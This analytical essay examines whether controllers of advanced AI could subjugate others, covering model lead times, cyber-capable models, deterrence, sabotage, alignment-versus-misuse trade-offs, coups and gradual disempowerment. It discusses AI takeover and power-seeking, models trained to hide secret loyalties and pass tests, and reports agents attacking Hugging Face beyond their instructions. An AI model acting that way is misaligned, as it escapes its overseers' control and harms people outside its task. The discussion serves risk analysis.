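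The lead among top AI models changes quickly. GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* (2026) reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the typical model kept it for about seven weeks. These figures are for individual models, so a company can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own leading model.

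The investor pitch that Amadori and colleagues quote doesn't look right so far. Companies trained the best models of 2025 and 2026, but others were only a few months behind them at the end of that period. Still, a lag of a few months is reassuring only while AI improves little in that time. If AI research sped up as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, followers could stay four months behind and still face an opponent with far better weapons.

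The race also looks closer between companies than between countries. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Competition among three American companies is a check on an ambitious executive at one of them, because customers can go to the other two, but it is less of a check on an American president who could give orders to all three.

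People who download an open-weight model also need chips to run it. If an opposition movement downloaded a model as good as the controllers' but had 1% of their computing power, it could run 1% as many AI workers. The lag figures compare the quality of single copies, but a struggle between two organisations also depends on how many copies each can run.

### Who may use the strongest models

These comparisons cover only models the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In 2026, developers also began withholding some capabilities from most customers.

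In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. It gave the model first to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI found many of them, although organisations may also have been looking harder.

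OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, and the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it planned to widen access later.

Such restrictions keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals, but they also let a private company decide who can defend themselves first. A bank in Project Glasswing could find its security flaws in April, while a bank outside had to use a weaker model. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind on hacking, the outside bank has to wait roughly that long for a comparable one.

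In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face tried to get help from closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it defended itself with GLM, an open model, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) calls this overstated, because attackers change tactics within a week, which a hospital can't do. Both may be right. No American company could stop Hugging Face from using the open model to protect itself, but attackers can use it just as freely.

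### Refusing to work or trade

People who can't match the controllers' AI might still refuse to cooperate, as the mass movements that brought down past governments did. Strikes lose their force once machines do all the work, but they might remain effective until quite late. Suppose a power station needs 20 kinds of work and machines can do 19 of them. The people who do the remaining kind can still shut it down. Their bargaining power doesn't shrink in proportion to the work machines take over. It may even grow, because there is more for them to stop, and then disappear when a machine learns the final task. Workers who expect this would do better to strike early, before the controllers know how much they can do without human workers.

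The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. An embargo by both could slow the leader's growth for years. But it couldn't switch off the chips the leader already had, so if it began after the leader had built its data centres, it would come too late to stop AI from improving its own software. Every supplier would also be tempted to break the embargo, because the leader would have plenty to offer in return. Cheap medicine or protection against a neighbour could be enough to persuade one.

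### Nuclear weapons

A country could fall to a tiny share of world output and still refuse orders, as long as nobody could force it to obey. Nuclear weapons, which nine states have, are the best way to deter others from using force.

Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks an army equipped with superintelligence would prevail even against nuclear deterrents. Better sensors could find hidden missiles and submarines, hackers could disable launch systems, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile.

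The attacker's missile defence would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country can still launch 200 warheads, and the defence has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is about 87%. If the defence has a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead, the chance that at least one gets through is still about 18%. The attacker can't test the whole defence against a real attack, so its leaders would have to trust their AI's estimate of how well it works. An error in the software could make every interceptor miss at once.

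Deterrence also depends on what the attacker is afraid of losing. If an elected government's attack led to the destruction of one of its own cities, many of its citizens would die and it would lose voters' support. A few controllers might accept the destruction of a city if they were safe in a bunker and no longer needed anyone's labour.

Nuclear weapons are useless against smaller steps. No government would start a nuclear war because a foreign company's AI approved its citizens' loans, or because a neighbour's army had switched to that company's software. A series of such steps could leave a country dependent without any one of them being serious enough to make a nuclear threat believable. Nuclear weapons also don't help citizens against their own rulers. If the controllers took over a nuclear state from within, its missiles would deter any foreign government that wanted to rescue the population.

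### Sabotaging the leading project

Rivals might try to stop anyone from gaining a dangerous lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let another gain sole control of superintelligence, and that rivals would sabotage any project that came close. The sabotage could begin with secret hacking to spoil a model's training, then escalate to attacks on power supplies and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Because each side knows this, each has a reason to hold back. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and recommends building data centres far from cities so that an attack wouldn't kill many people.

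Rivals would have a motive to catch up or resist. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a country with the only superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Data centres are also large, need a lot of electricity and can't move.

Critics doubt that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project would work as well as nuclear deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but rivals may disagree about when an AI project has become dangerous or not know how far it has progressed. Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government could miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and start a war over an ordinary training run. The danger is greatest if AI improves mainly through better algorithms, which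 satellites can't detect.

Sabotage also tends to delay a programme without ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy a model if someone has kept a copy elsewhere. In a race as close as the present one, the damage might just put another company in the same country in the lead.

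A few months' delay could still matter a great deal if others used it to catch up or negotiate. Weaker states could take part too, at least in the hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users to create working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A leading AI project would be a much harder target, and its own AI would help defend it.

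The nuclear weapons that protect weaker states also deter sabotage against the leading ones. A country that bombed an American or Chinese data centre would risk retaliation, so threats of open attack are least credible against the two countries most likely to lead. They would be more credible against a company that its government no longer controlled, especially if that government wanted the attack to succeed.

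### Building separate systems

People can refuse the controllers' AI much more easily if they have another one, even if it isn't the best. A clinic that reads scans with last year's model may miss a few tumours that the newest one would find, but it can treat its patients without the controllers' permission. Armies and security services, however, need AI that can compete with their opponents' AI. A six-month lag could therefore be harmless for a bank's loan department but disastrous for its computer security team.

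The alternatives already seem good enough for everyday purposes. The research firm RedMonk thinks open-weight models reached that level between April and July 2026, @IT reports. On OpenRouter, a service that lets customers choose among many models, Chinese models rose from 4.5% of companies' use in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. The share among all companies is probably much lower, because OpenRouter attracts customers who like to shop around, but the rise shows how quickly companies can switch.

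A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer goes bankrupt, changes its prices or falls out with the user's government. The developer can't cut anyone off from it. But the developer could have built a secret loyalty into the model before publishing it, and users would depend on the developer for a better version.

That better version may not come, because training a leading model is expensive and a company that gives it away has no obvious way to earn the money back. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but kept Muse Spark closed, and RedMonk finds that developers in general now wait longer before they publish. Most of the best open models come from China, whose government supports them for its own reasons. If China changed its policy, the rest of the world would keep the models it had already downloaded, while closed models kept improving.

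Governments can also try to block access to open models. In late July 2026, less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then published a letter against restrictions on open models. By the end of the week, 235 companies had signed it, including Google and OpenAI, even though they sell closed models. A small group that wanted everyone to depend on its system would need a similar ban, which much of the industry would currently oppose.

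## Would the controllers themselves stay in control of the AI?

The argument's five premises lead to its conclusion only if the AI obeys the controllers. A group could outpace or deter every rival and still fail to rule anyone if its AI ignored its instructions.

The people who direct an AI can use it to subordinate others only if it obeys them and they still understand what to ask of it. For example, a country's directors of AI might tell it to run the hospitals more cheaply. If it obeys them, it cuts costs, and it would also move a critic down the waiting list if they asked. If it pursues its own goals, it may cut costs only to keep the directors happy while it gathers enough money and computing power to ignore them. The directors could also lose control even if the AI in each hospital follows every instruction. Each hospital may have to give it more decisions to keep up with the others,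 until the directors no longer understand the hospitals well enough to change anything and nobody controls the outcome.

Chin and colleagues point out that whether someone is in control depends on whom we mean and at what level. A director may be able to stop any pension in the country but not switch off the AI, because the country would no longer function without it. They add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

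### Why more obedient AI can be more dangerous

AI companies try to prevent an AI takeover through alignment, which means making an AI try to do what its designers or users want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that successful alignment can lower the risk of a takeover while raising the risk that people use AI to subjugate others. The paper discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that does virtually all intellectual work much better than people.

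AGI that isn't aligned poses a danger because power and resources help with almost any goal. An AI whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. If it were strong enough to disempower humanity, it would have a reason to do so even if it weren't hostile to anyone.

One objection is that a moderate amount of power is usually enough to achieve a goal, and that seizing more has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that some goals, such as proving theorems, have no natural limit, and that a takeover would have only small downsides for a far superior AI. Another objection is that an AI may act on many separate habits from its training, each triggered by a particular situation, rather than plan towards one goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that AGI would almost certainly be able to plan, and that the habits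 might include gathering power.

These replies are weaker for AI that is only somewhat stronger than people. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* notes that the usual argument relies heavily on AI being able to take over very easily and in many ways. If an AI had a 10% chance of taking over and people would delete it if it failed, it might do better to keep proving theorems.

AGI that obeys its operators creates a different danger, because it would also obey them if they tried to seize power. The philosopher Simon Friederich, whom Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss, argued in 2023 that a few people with a monopoly on such AI could have far more power than any present technology provides. A disobedient AI would be much less useful to them, because seizing a country takes many steps and the AI might abandon the plan at any point. Such an AI could still help with a single terrible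 act, such as making a biological weapon.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a badly aligned AI has a 20% chance of seizing power and is too unreliable for its operators to seize power with it. Better training cuts the chance of an AI takeover to 5%, but in the other 95% of cases the operators have an AI they could use to seize power. If the chance that they would do so is 10%, the total risk that the AI or its operators seize power falls from 20% to 14.5%. If the chance is 30%, the total risk rises to 33.5%. The training reduces the total risk only if the chance of abuse is below about 16%.

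Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then look at how developers align models today. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, or on ratings by another model that follows written principles. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity directly to make it more honest or helpful. A developer can use these general tools to make a model refuse to help terrorists or to make it favour the developer's chief executive. The researchers who introduced training on written principles acknowledged that it makes harmful systems easier to build.

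Designers are the most obvious danger because they have the model and the skill to change it. A government could force them to use that skill, and someone who stole the model could do much the same. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their conclusion is speculative and rests on a few techniques. They don't recommend giving up on alignment, since it may prevent more harm than it enables.

### Does every kind of alignment carry this risk?

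Whether alignment raises the risk of misuse depends on whose goals the AI shares. An AI aligned with one executive can be used against everyone else, and one aligned with a country's voters can be used against foreigners. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that an AI aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally would leave nobody outside the group. They conclude that, contrary to what Friederich's argument suggests, alignment doesn't by definition increase the risk of misuse.

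Whether the controllers stay in control also depends on whether the AI's goals change when theirs do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI dynamically aligned if it adopts whatever goals its controllers have now, and statically aligned if it keeps the goals they had when they trained it. Static alignment makes misuse harder but loss of control more likely. If a general trains drones to share his goal of defending the border, and a year later wants them to surround parliament, dynamically aligned drones will do it. Statically aligned drones are useless for his coup, but they might also go on shooting at the border after the government has signed a peace treaty.

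Developers could train AI to put the law above its operators. The drones would then refuse to surround parliament, and a legitimate government could still tell them to stand down. Of the available options, this probably comes closest to reducing both risks. But it protects people only as well as the law does. A president who controls the legislature can change the law first, and the drones will enforce the new one. The law may also give foreigners very little protection. And in a constitutional crisis, when judges disagree about who is in charge, the drones have to act on somebody's interpretation.

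AI that served broad human interests would refuse harmful orders even if they were legal. But people disagree about what is good for everyone, so somebody has to choose what the AI will aim for. If the designers choose badly, the resistance that reduces the risk of misuse may also make the AI harder to correct. An AI strong enough to protect everyone's interests against all opposition could also take over by itself, whether its intentions were good or bad.

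Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or switch it off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that anyone who can correct an AI can also redirect it. This applies even to law-abiding AI and AI that serves everyone, as long as developers can retrain it, so an AI's current loyalties matter less if one person can secretly change them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore favour work that doesn't make AI easier to redirect. Robustness research is meant to keep an AI's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, and control research is meant to limit what an AI can do even if nobody trusts it. Risk assessments by outsiders and a slower race between developers could also reduce both dangers. But a perfectly robust AI with badly chosen goals would be very hard to fix.

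### Can plotters trust their AI?

A president who planned to overthrow the constitution with AI couldn't ask his officials to supervise the AI, because most of them would oppose the plan. Finnveden, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, made this point in an online discussion of the report. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, with hardly anyone watching it. If its goals differed from theirs, it could then very easily keep that power.

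Finnveden was answering a commenter who wondered if a coup might be better than risking an AI takeover. Suppose an AI takeover has a 20% chance of happening and would destroy all the value of the future, while rule by a few people would destroy only a tenth of that value. A coup that ruled out an AI takeover would then halve the expected loss, from 20% to 10%.

But a coup can't make a disobedient AI obedient. If the AI is obedient (an 80% chance), the plotters win and the loss is 10%. If it isn't, the AI wins and everything is lost. The expected loss is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%, so the coup is worse than doing nothing. The difference would be larger if ordinary supervision would have caught some disobedient AI in time.

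Finnveden thought an AI takeover would be much less likely after a successful coup. Developers in that country would no longer be racing each other, and an AI capable of taking over a country would already have handed it to the person who gave the order. Another participant in the discussion doubted this because the race with other countries would probably continue, and a misaligned AI might keep a human ruler in place as long as he was useful. This participant also thought that a society careless enough to allow a coup had probably neglected basic AI safety. Finnveden granted that a ruler might believe he was in charge while the AI was using him. Whether that counts as a human or an AI takeover is a matter of definition.

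Plotters might be too afraid of their own AI to attempt a takeover. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, imagined a chief executive who is 95% sure that the company's AI has no hidden goals. Filan argued that such people already have comfortable lives, so a one in 20 chance of disaster should deter them. Davidson answered that a company about to release the AI anyway has already accepted that chance, and that training in a secret loyalty might not increase it much. But he agreed that plotters would have to get their AI into the army before rival companies did, which would mean moving faster than was cautious, and that fear of misalignment would make them hesitate.

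Davidson also expects plotters to have an opportunity before AI can plot well by itself. A company with a million AI researchers could teach a model to hide a loyalty and pass specific tests, whereas a model with its own agenda would have to work out alone how to pass tests it had never seen. If he is right, the first people able to try a coup will have less to fear from their AI than those who come later.

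Even if the plotters' AI obeyed them, they might not be able to control an automated army. Davidson told AXRP that such an army would probably consist of hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways. The plotters' AI would have to help design them so that they all ultimately obeyed the plotters, while military contractors checked the designs for flaws. He thinks this might be too difficult for a company's leaders.

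Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and considers an AI takeover about as likely. He calls the coup figure "very made up", and the two estimates are best read as a judgement that neither danger is clearly larger.

It is also unclear whether a takeover by people or by AI would be worse. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* compares the kind of person who would seize power with the kind of AI that would, because neither is likely to be typical. We know roughly how much people's values vary, and most people like friendship, games and happiness, but we know much less about the values of future AI. If AIs' values vary more than people's, an AI that seized power could be much further from the average AI than a dictator is from the average person. This is a reason to worry more about AI, although Davidson has argued that a single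 person taking over the world might still be worse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do. The attack is evidence that developers can't yet rely on AI to stay within its instructions. It is much weaker evidence that AI will seize power, because agents can break into a company without trying to gain power over people.

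If internal tests showed that a new model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, its developer could hold it back. That would protect other people, but the developer would give up a valuable product, and a company under more pressure might release such a model anyway.

Nobody has shown that an OpenAI executive ordered the attack on Hugging Face or planned to gain power from it, so the attack isn't evidence about deliberate misuse by people in charge. It also doesn't test whether a model would obey an executive who did give such an order. An AI that exceeds its instructions during a difficult hacking test may still follow them when it reads people's messages or blocks their payments.

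A would-be ruler could take the attack as a warning, since agents that ignore the limits of a test might also ignore the limits he sets for them in a coup. But developers have good reason to make their agents more obedient, if only because customers won't pay for agents that attack other companies. If they succeed, they will also remove one obstacle to using AI to rule people.

### When nobody is in charge

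People could also lose their influence without a coup or an AI rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create and spread it. If AI takes over these roles, these institutions will have less reason to give people what they want.

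Competition would drive the change. Suppose two delivery companies use AI to plan their routes. One asks a manager to approve every plan, and the other doesn't. The second is faster and cheaper, so the first dismisses the manager or loses its customers. Ministries and armies face similar pressure. People in general could lose influence this way even if nobody wants that to happen and each AI does exactly what its owner asks.

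People could try to use one institution to correct another, for example by voting for laws that restrain companies. But rich companies can influence politics, and AI may produce much of the news that voters see. Kulveit and colleagues worry that as people lose influence in one area, they will find it harder to defend their influence in the others.

The skills needed to take back control could also disappear. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions that skip human deliberation because it is slow. Officials then get less practice, which makes skipping deliberation look even more sensible the next time. In Sahoo's simulation, people pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. These figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not from data about real governments, so they are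 no use as a forecast. The loss of skill is still plausible, because it could happen without bad intentions and each step saves money.

Owning an AI company and getting richer from it doesn't put someone in control. If the head of the faster delivery company brought back human approval, he might lose his customers, and his shareholders could replace him. Nobody is really in charge as long as every owner who tries to change course loses out to competitors. But if one company beat all the others, its owner could change course freely. Gradual disempowerment could therefore end in the rule of a few people, even if nobody had planned it.

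Obedient AI might also help people notice the problem. An honest assistant could tell voters that they were losing influence and suggest what to do. But the delivery company's owner may understand what is happening and still be unable to stop unless the other owners stop too. AI would have to help the owners make an agreement and check that everyone kept it.

### Why economies support people who produce nothing

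Modern economies already support many people who don't work, including children, people with severe disabilities and pensioners such as the retired bus driver. She still gets her pension long after institutions stopped needing her, which is a good reason to doubt that people without jobs must end up with nothing.

She gets the pension for several reasons. She can vote, and so can younger people who expect to retire. Her working children would be angry if the state let her starve. She paid contributions for decades, and today's workers would resist paying theirs if the government broke its promise to her. Many people also think it would be wrong to abandon her.

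If AI did nearly all the work, some of these reasons would weaken. The government would no longer need contributions from today's workers, and her children couldn't threaten to strike. Her vote would protect her only if elections still decided what the government did. The belief that abandoning her would be wrong doesn't depend on anyone's work, but it helps her only if people who hold it have some power.

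Supporting people who no longer work might become cheap. If AI made the economy 100 times as large, today's output would be 1% of the new output. The government could give everyone today's standard of living for no more than that, unless demand from data centres and robot factories made land and energy much more expensive. But the government could also keep the 1%, and people who no longer worked would have few ways to force it to pay.

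## Would the controllers treat everyone else well?

The controllers might support other people even if nobody could force them to. They might care about others, or helping might take so few of their resources that refusing would be more trouble. Some writers think rule by a few could be better than the competition it replaced. The evidence on how the controllers would behave comes from laboratory experiments, oil states and dictatorships. All of it needs some adjustment, because no dictator has ever been as secure as the controllers would be.

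### Why it might go well

In a benevolent transition, the controllers use their power for everyone's good and perhaps later give it up. 80,000 Hours thinks extreme concentration of power would probably be bad, but it lists several reasons for hope. A developer without rivals could take as long as it needed to make its AI safe. Great powers couldn't go to war if one country held all the power. Terrorists would find it harder to make biological weapons if only one group had AI that could help them.

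Bostrom thinks any singleton could solve problems that independent states may never solve. Arms races are expensive even when they don't lead to war, and each side keeps spending because the other does. A singleton could forbid them. It could also prevent a race to settle space, in which everyone would use up resources to arrive first. It needn't interfere much with daily life, because a superintelligent machine could enforce a few basic rules so discreetly that people hardly noticed it.

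Secure rulers would also have less reason to be cruel. Dictators jail journalists and torture dissidents partly because they are afraid of losing power. If nobody could remove the controllers, critics would be no threat to them. The controllers might also be decent people who never wanted power. The head of an AI company might see her rivals about to release dangerous AI and take over because she could think of no other way to stop them.

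80,000 Hours doesn't find these arguments very convincing. Regulation, treaties and safer AI could reduce the same dangers without putting a few people in charge of everything. The struggle to become that group could make the contenders reckless, and that danger has to be weighed against the peace a monopoly might bring. Rulers also commit atrocities out of spite or fanaticism. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and much of the killing did nothing to make the regime safer.

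### Protection from dangerous inventions

The most developed argument for strong central control is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks we have avoided black balls so far only by luck. Nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If anyone could build a nuclear weapon from a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass, and one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, about 8,000 people would try.

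According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

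The protection needed would depend on the kind of danger. Each state would have to watch its own citizens closely to stop individuals from building bombs at home. If a weapon favoured whoever struck first, the world would need an authority above states to stop them from using it. An engineered disease might require both, since a pandemic could start in a single country that refused to monitor its people and spread to everyone else.

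Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and alerts a human officer when it detects suspicious activity. If this cost $140 per person a year, monitoring all of humanity would cost less than 1% of world output. He says governments might have to build such a system in advance, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

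Controllers who wanted to find every critic could do it for the same low price. Bostrom acknowledges that a surveillance system on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designing it so that several independent parties must approve its use and officials see only the information they need. He does not say whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it justifies far less power than the controllers would have. Preventing a plague requires the power to stop acts that almost everyone condemns, but not the power to cancel a critic's pension. Bostrom says one dominant superpower could provide the necessary global control, but he also mentions strong institutions shared by many countries. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.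 Bostrom's argument is a good reason to want some central powers, but it is little evidence of how their holders would behave.

### How much would generosity cost?

If the economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of output could pay everyone alive today the current average income, about $14,000 a year. For the more than 800 million people who now live on less than $3 a day, that would be over ten times as much.

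At that price, the controllers would hardly have to care about anyone. Imagine a controller who values both his own projects and other people's welfare, and who gets equal satisfaction from each doubling of what he spends on either. If he gives away a share s of output, his satisfaction is

ln(1 − s) + w × ln(s)

where w is how much he cares about everyone else compared with his own projects. He does best by choosing s = w ÷ (1 + w). If w is 0.01, he gives away just under 1%. Someone who cares about the rest of humanity a hundredth as much as about his own projects would therefore keep everyone at roughly today's average income. This is probably the best argument for expecting a tolerable outcome from ordinary, selfish people.

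But the formula assumes that the more he spends on himself, the less he gains from spending more. A controller who wants to settle as many planets as possible, and values the millionth as much as the first, may not think 1% is small. It would equal everything the world produces today, and he could use it to settle more planets. And if he doesn't care about other people at all, w is zero and he gives them nothing, however little of his wealth it would take to help them.

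People already leave some problems unsolved that would cost little to fix. Paying $3 a day to 800 million people would cost about $880 billion a year, less than 1% of world output, and would end the most extreme poverty even if the recipients had no other income. Most rich people don't want the poor to suffer, but wars, corrupt officials and arguments over who should pay get in the way. A supporter of a benevolent transition can fairly reply that a singleton could overcome these obstacles, though the people in charge would still have to want to overcome them.

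The controllers would also have to keep wanting to support everyone else. If there is a 1% chance each year that they stop paying, the chance that they pay for a whole century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. People who had given up their farms and lost their skills might die during even a short interruption, before the controllers resumed paying.

### Who would end up in charge?

People who seize power are unlikely to be typical. Suppose 10,000 people have the opportunity, and 1% of them are ruthless. If 30% of the ruthless people tried to seize power but only 1% of the others did, 30 ruthless people and 99 others would try, so 23% of those who tried would be ruthless. These numbers are invented, but ruthless people will be overrepresented whenever they are more likely than others to try.

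The effect is weaker if nobody has to seize power. Someone whose company gradually outgrew its rivals may have been lucky or good at business, and needn't be especially cruel. People who take over reluctantly, to prevent something worse, might even be kinder than average. But outsiders would find it hard to identify them, because ambitious people would claim the same motive.

A decent group can also end up with a ruthless leader. In 1924, after Lenin's death, seven men sat on the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union. By the end of 1940, only Stalin was still alive. He had four of the others executed and Trotsky assassinated, and the sixth shot himself as the secret police closed in. All seven had been revolutionaries willing to use violence, but Stalin was probably the worst of them. Controllers who could use AI against one another might be in just as much danger from each other.

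### What power does to people

Power may also change people who started out with good intentions. Comparing powerful people with others can't show this, because corrupt people may be more likely to seek power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided that problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015) by assigning power at random to business students at a Swiss university.

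In the first experiment, 162 students each decided how to divide money between themselves and one or three anonymous followers, who had no say. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. Every leader could give up 10 points to help the followers, or gain 50 points by taking 60 from them. Some leaders could also gain 150 by taking 180. Each choice that enriched the leader reduced the group's total.

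An estimated 39% of leaders with one follower and no option to take 180 enriched themselves. The figure was about 60% among leaders with either more followers or the option to take 180, and 78% among leaders with both.

The second experiment tested whether people would break a rule they had agreed to. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% chose the option that enriched the leader at the group's expense. The researchers announced this result, and the leaders then made decisions over 15 rounds. Some leaders, chosen at random, gained two more followers after five rounds and the more harmful option after ten.

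Among leaders who hadn't endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those with little power never used it in the last ten rounds, compared with only 19% of those with more power. Students who scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) also stress that not everyone misuses power, so choosing the right people might help a little.

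However, the experiments changed more than power. When a leader had three followers, they shared the loss, so each lost 20 points instead of 60. Some leaders may have taken the money because nobody would lose much. The extra option also offered a bigger reward. The results therefore combine the effects of more power, more temptation and less visible harm to each person.

The students resembled controllers who can't be removed, in that their followers couldn't punish or replace them. But the students divided tens of dollars among strangers for a short time, and nobody's life depended on it. Controllers who already owned almost everything might also be less tempted by a little more. The experiments give us reason to doubt that good intentions will last, but we can't infer from them how many controllers would let people starve.

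### Rulers who don't need their people

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine worry that governments will neglect people whose work and taxes they no longer need. For example, such a government would gain nothing from building good schools for children who will never work.

Drago and Laine named the idea after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and governments still need people to manage it.

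A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to the comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* of rich Norway with the very poor Congo, because the two countries differ in too many ways. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better pair. Both had natural resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and in each an autocrat who came to power in the 1970s ruled for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

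Eibl and Hertog, in *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), attribute the difference to what the rulers feared. In the 1960s and 1970s, rebels in Oman wanted to overthrow the monarchy, and the sultan used welfare to win people over. They also compared countries around the world with and without such threats. They found that threats improved welfare only in oil-rich countries, and only when the rebels wanted to take over the central government rather than, for example, form a separate state.

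This finding undermines the hope that secure rulers would be kind. As 80,000 Hours points out, controllers whom nobody could overthrow would have less reason to torture dissidents. But the threat of overthrow also gave the sultan of Oman a reason to build hospitals, and the controllers would not have that reason. Their treatment of everyone else would depend on what they happened to want.

Frightened rulers don't always choose welfare either. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) argues that Gulf governments have a reason to exaggerate security threats, because doing so buys support more cheaply than sharing money. Generous rulers may also leave some people out. Noria Research describes how oil paid for schools, health care and housing for the citizens of Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman, and also helped those citizens exploit migrant workers. Controllers of AI could likewise treat their own country well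 and still neglect most of the world.

Some researchers doubt that resources are to blame. Victor Menaldo argues that the institutions a country had before it discovered oil matter more, according to the University of Washington's *Book by political scientist Victor Menaldo debunks notion of resource curse* (2016). Norway fits this view, since it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine agree that good institutions can overcome the resource curse. But the controllers in the present argument are no longer constrained by courts and parliaments like those that protected Norwegians, so Norway's example gives no reason to expect them to treat everyone else well. It does give a reason to keep those institutions strong before anyone gains that much control.

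Rulers can also lose their resource income. Ahmed, Schwab and Werker studied developing countries that received large transfers from oil producers after oil prices rose in the 1970s. When the money stopped, some of the recipients eventually became democracies. Controllers with productive AI might never lose their income this way.

Drago and Laine fear that a state which taxed its AI companies to support its people would fall behind states that didn't. This argument is weaker if a single group rules the world, because a group without competitors could be generous without falling behind, although it still wouldn't need anyone's work.

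### How autocrats have governed

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson, estimates that a country that became a democracy was about 20% richer after 25 years than it would otherwise have been, or roughly 0.7% of extra growth a year. The paper examined 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. It took each country's earlier growth into account because countries often become democratic during an economic crisis, which can make democracy look better or worse than it is. Some autocracies have also grown rich quickly, such as Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew, and supporters of strong leaders often point to them.

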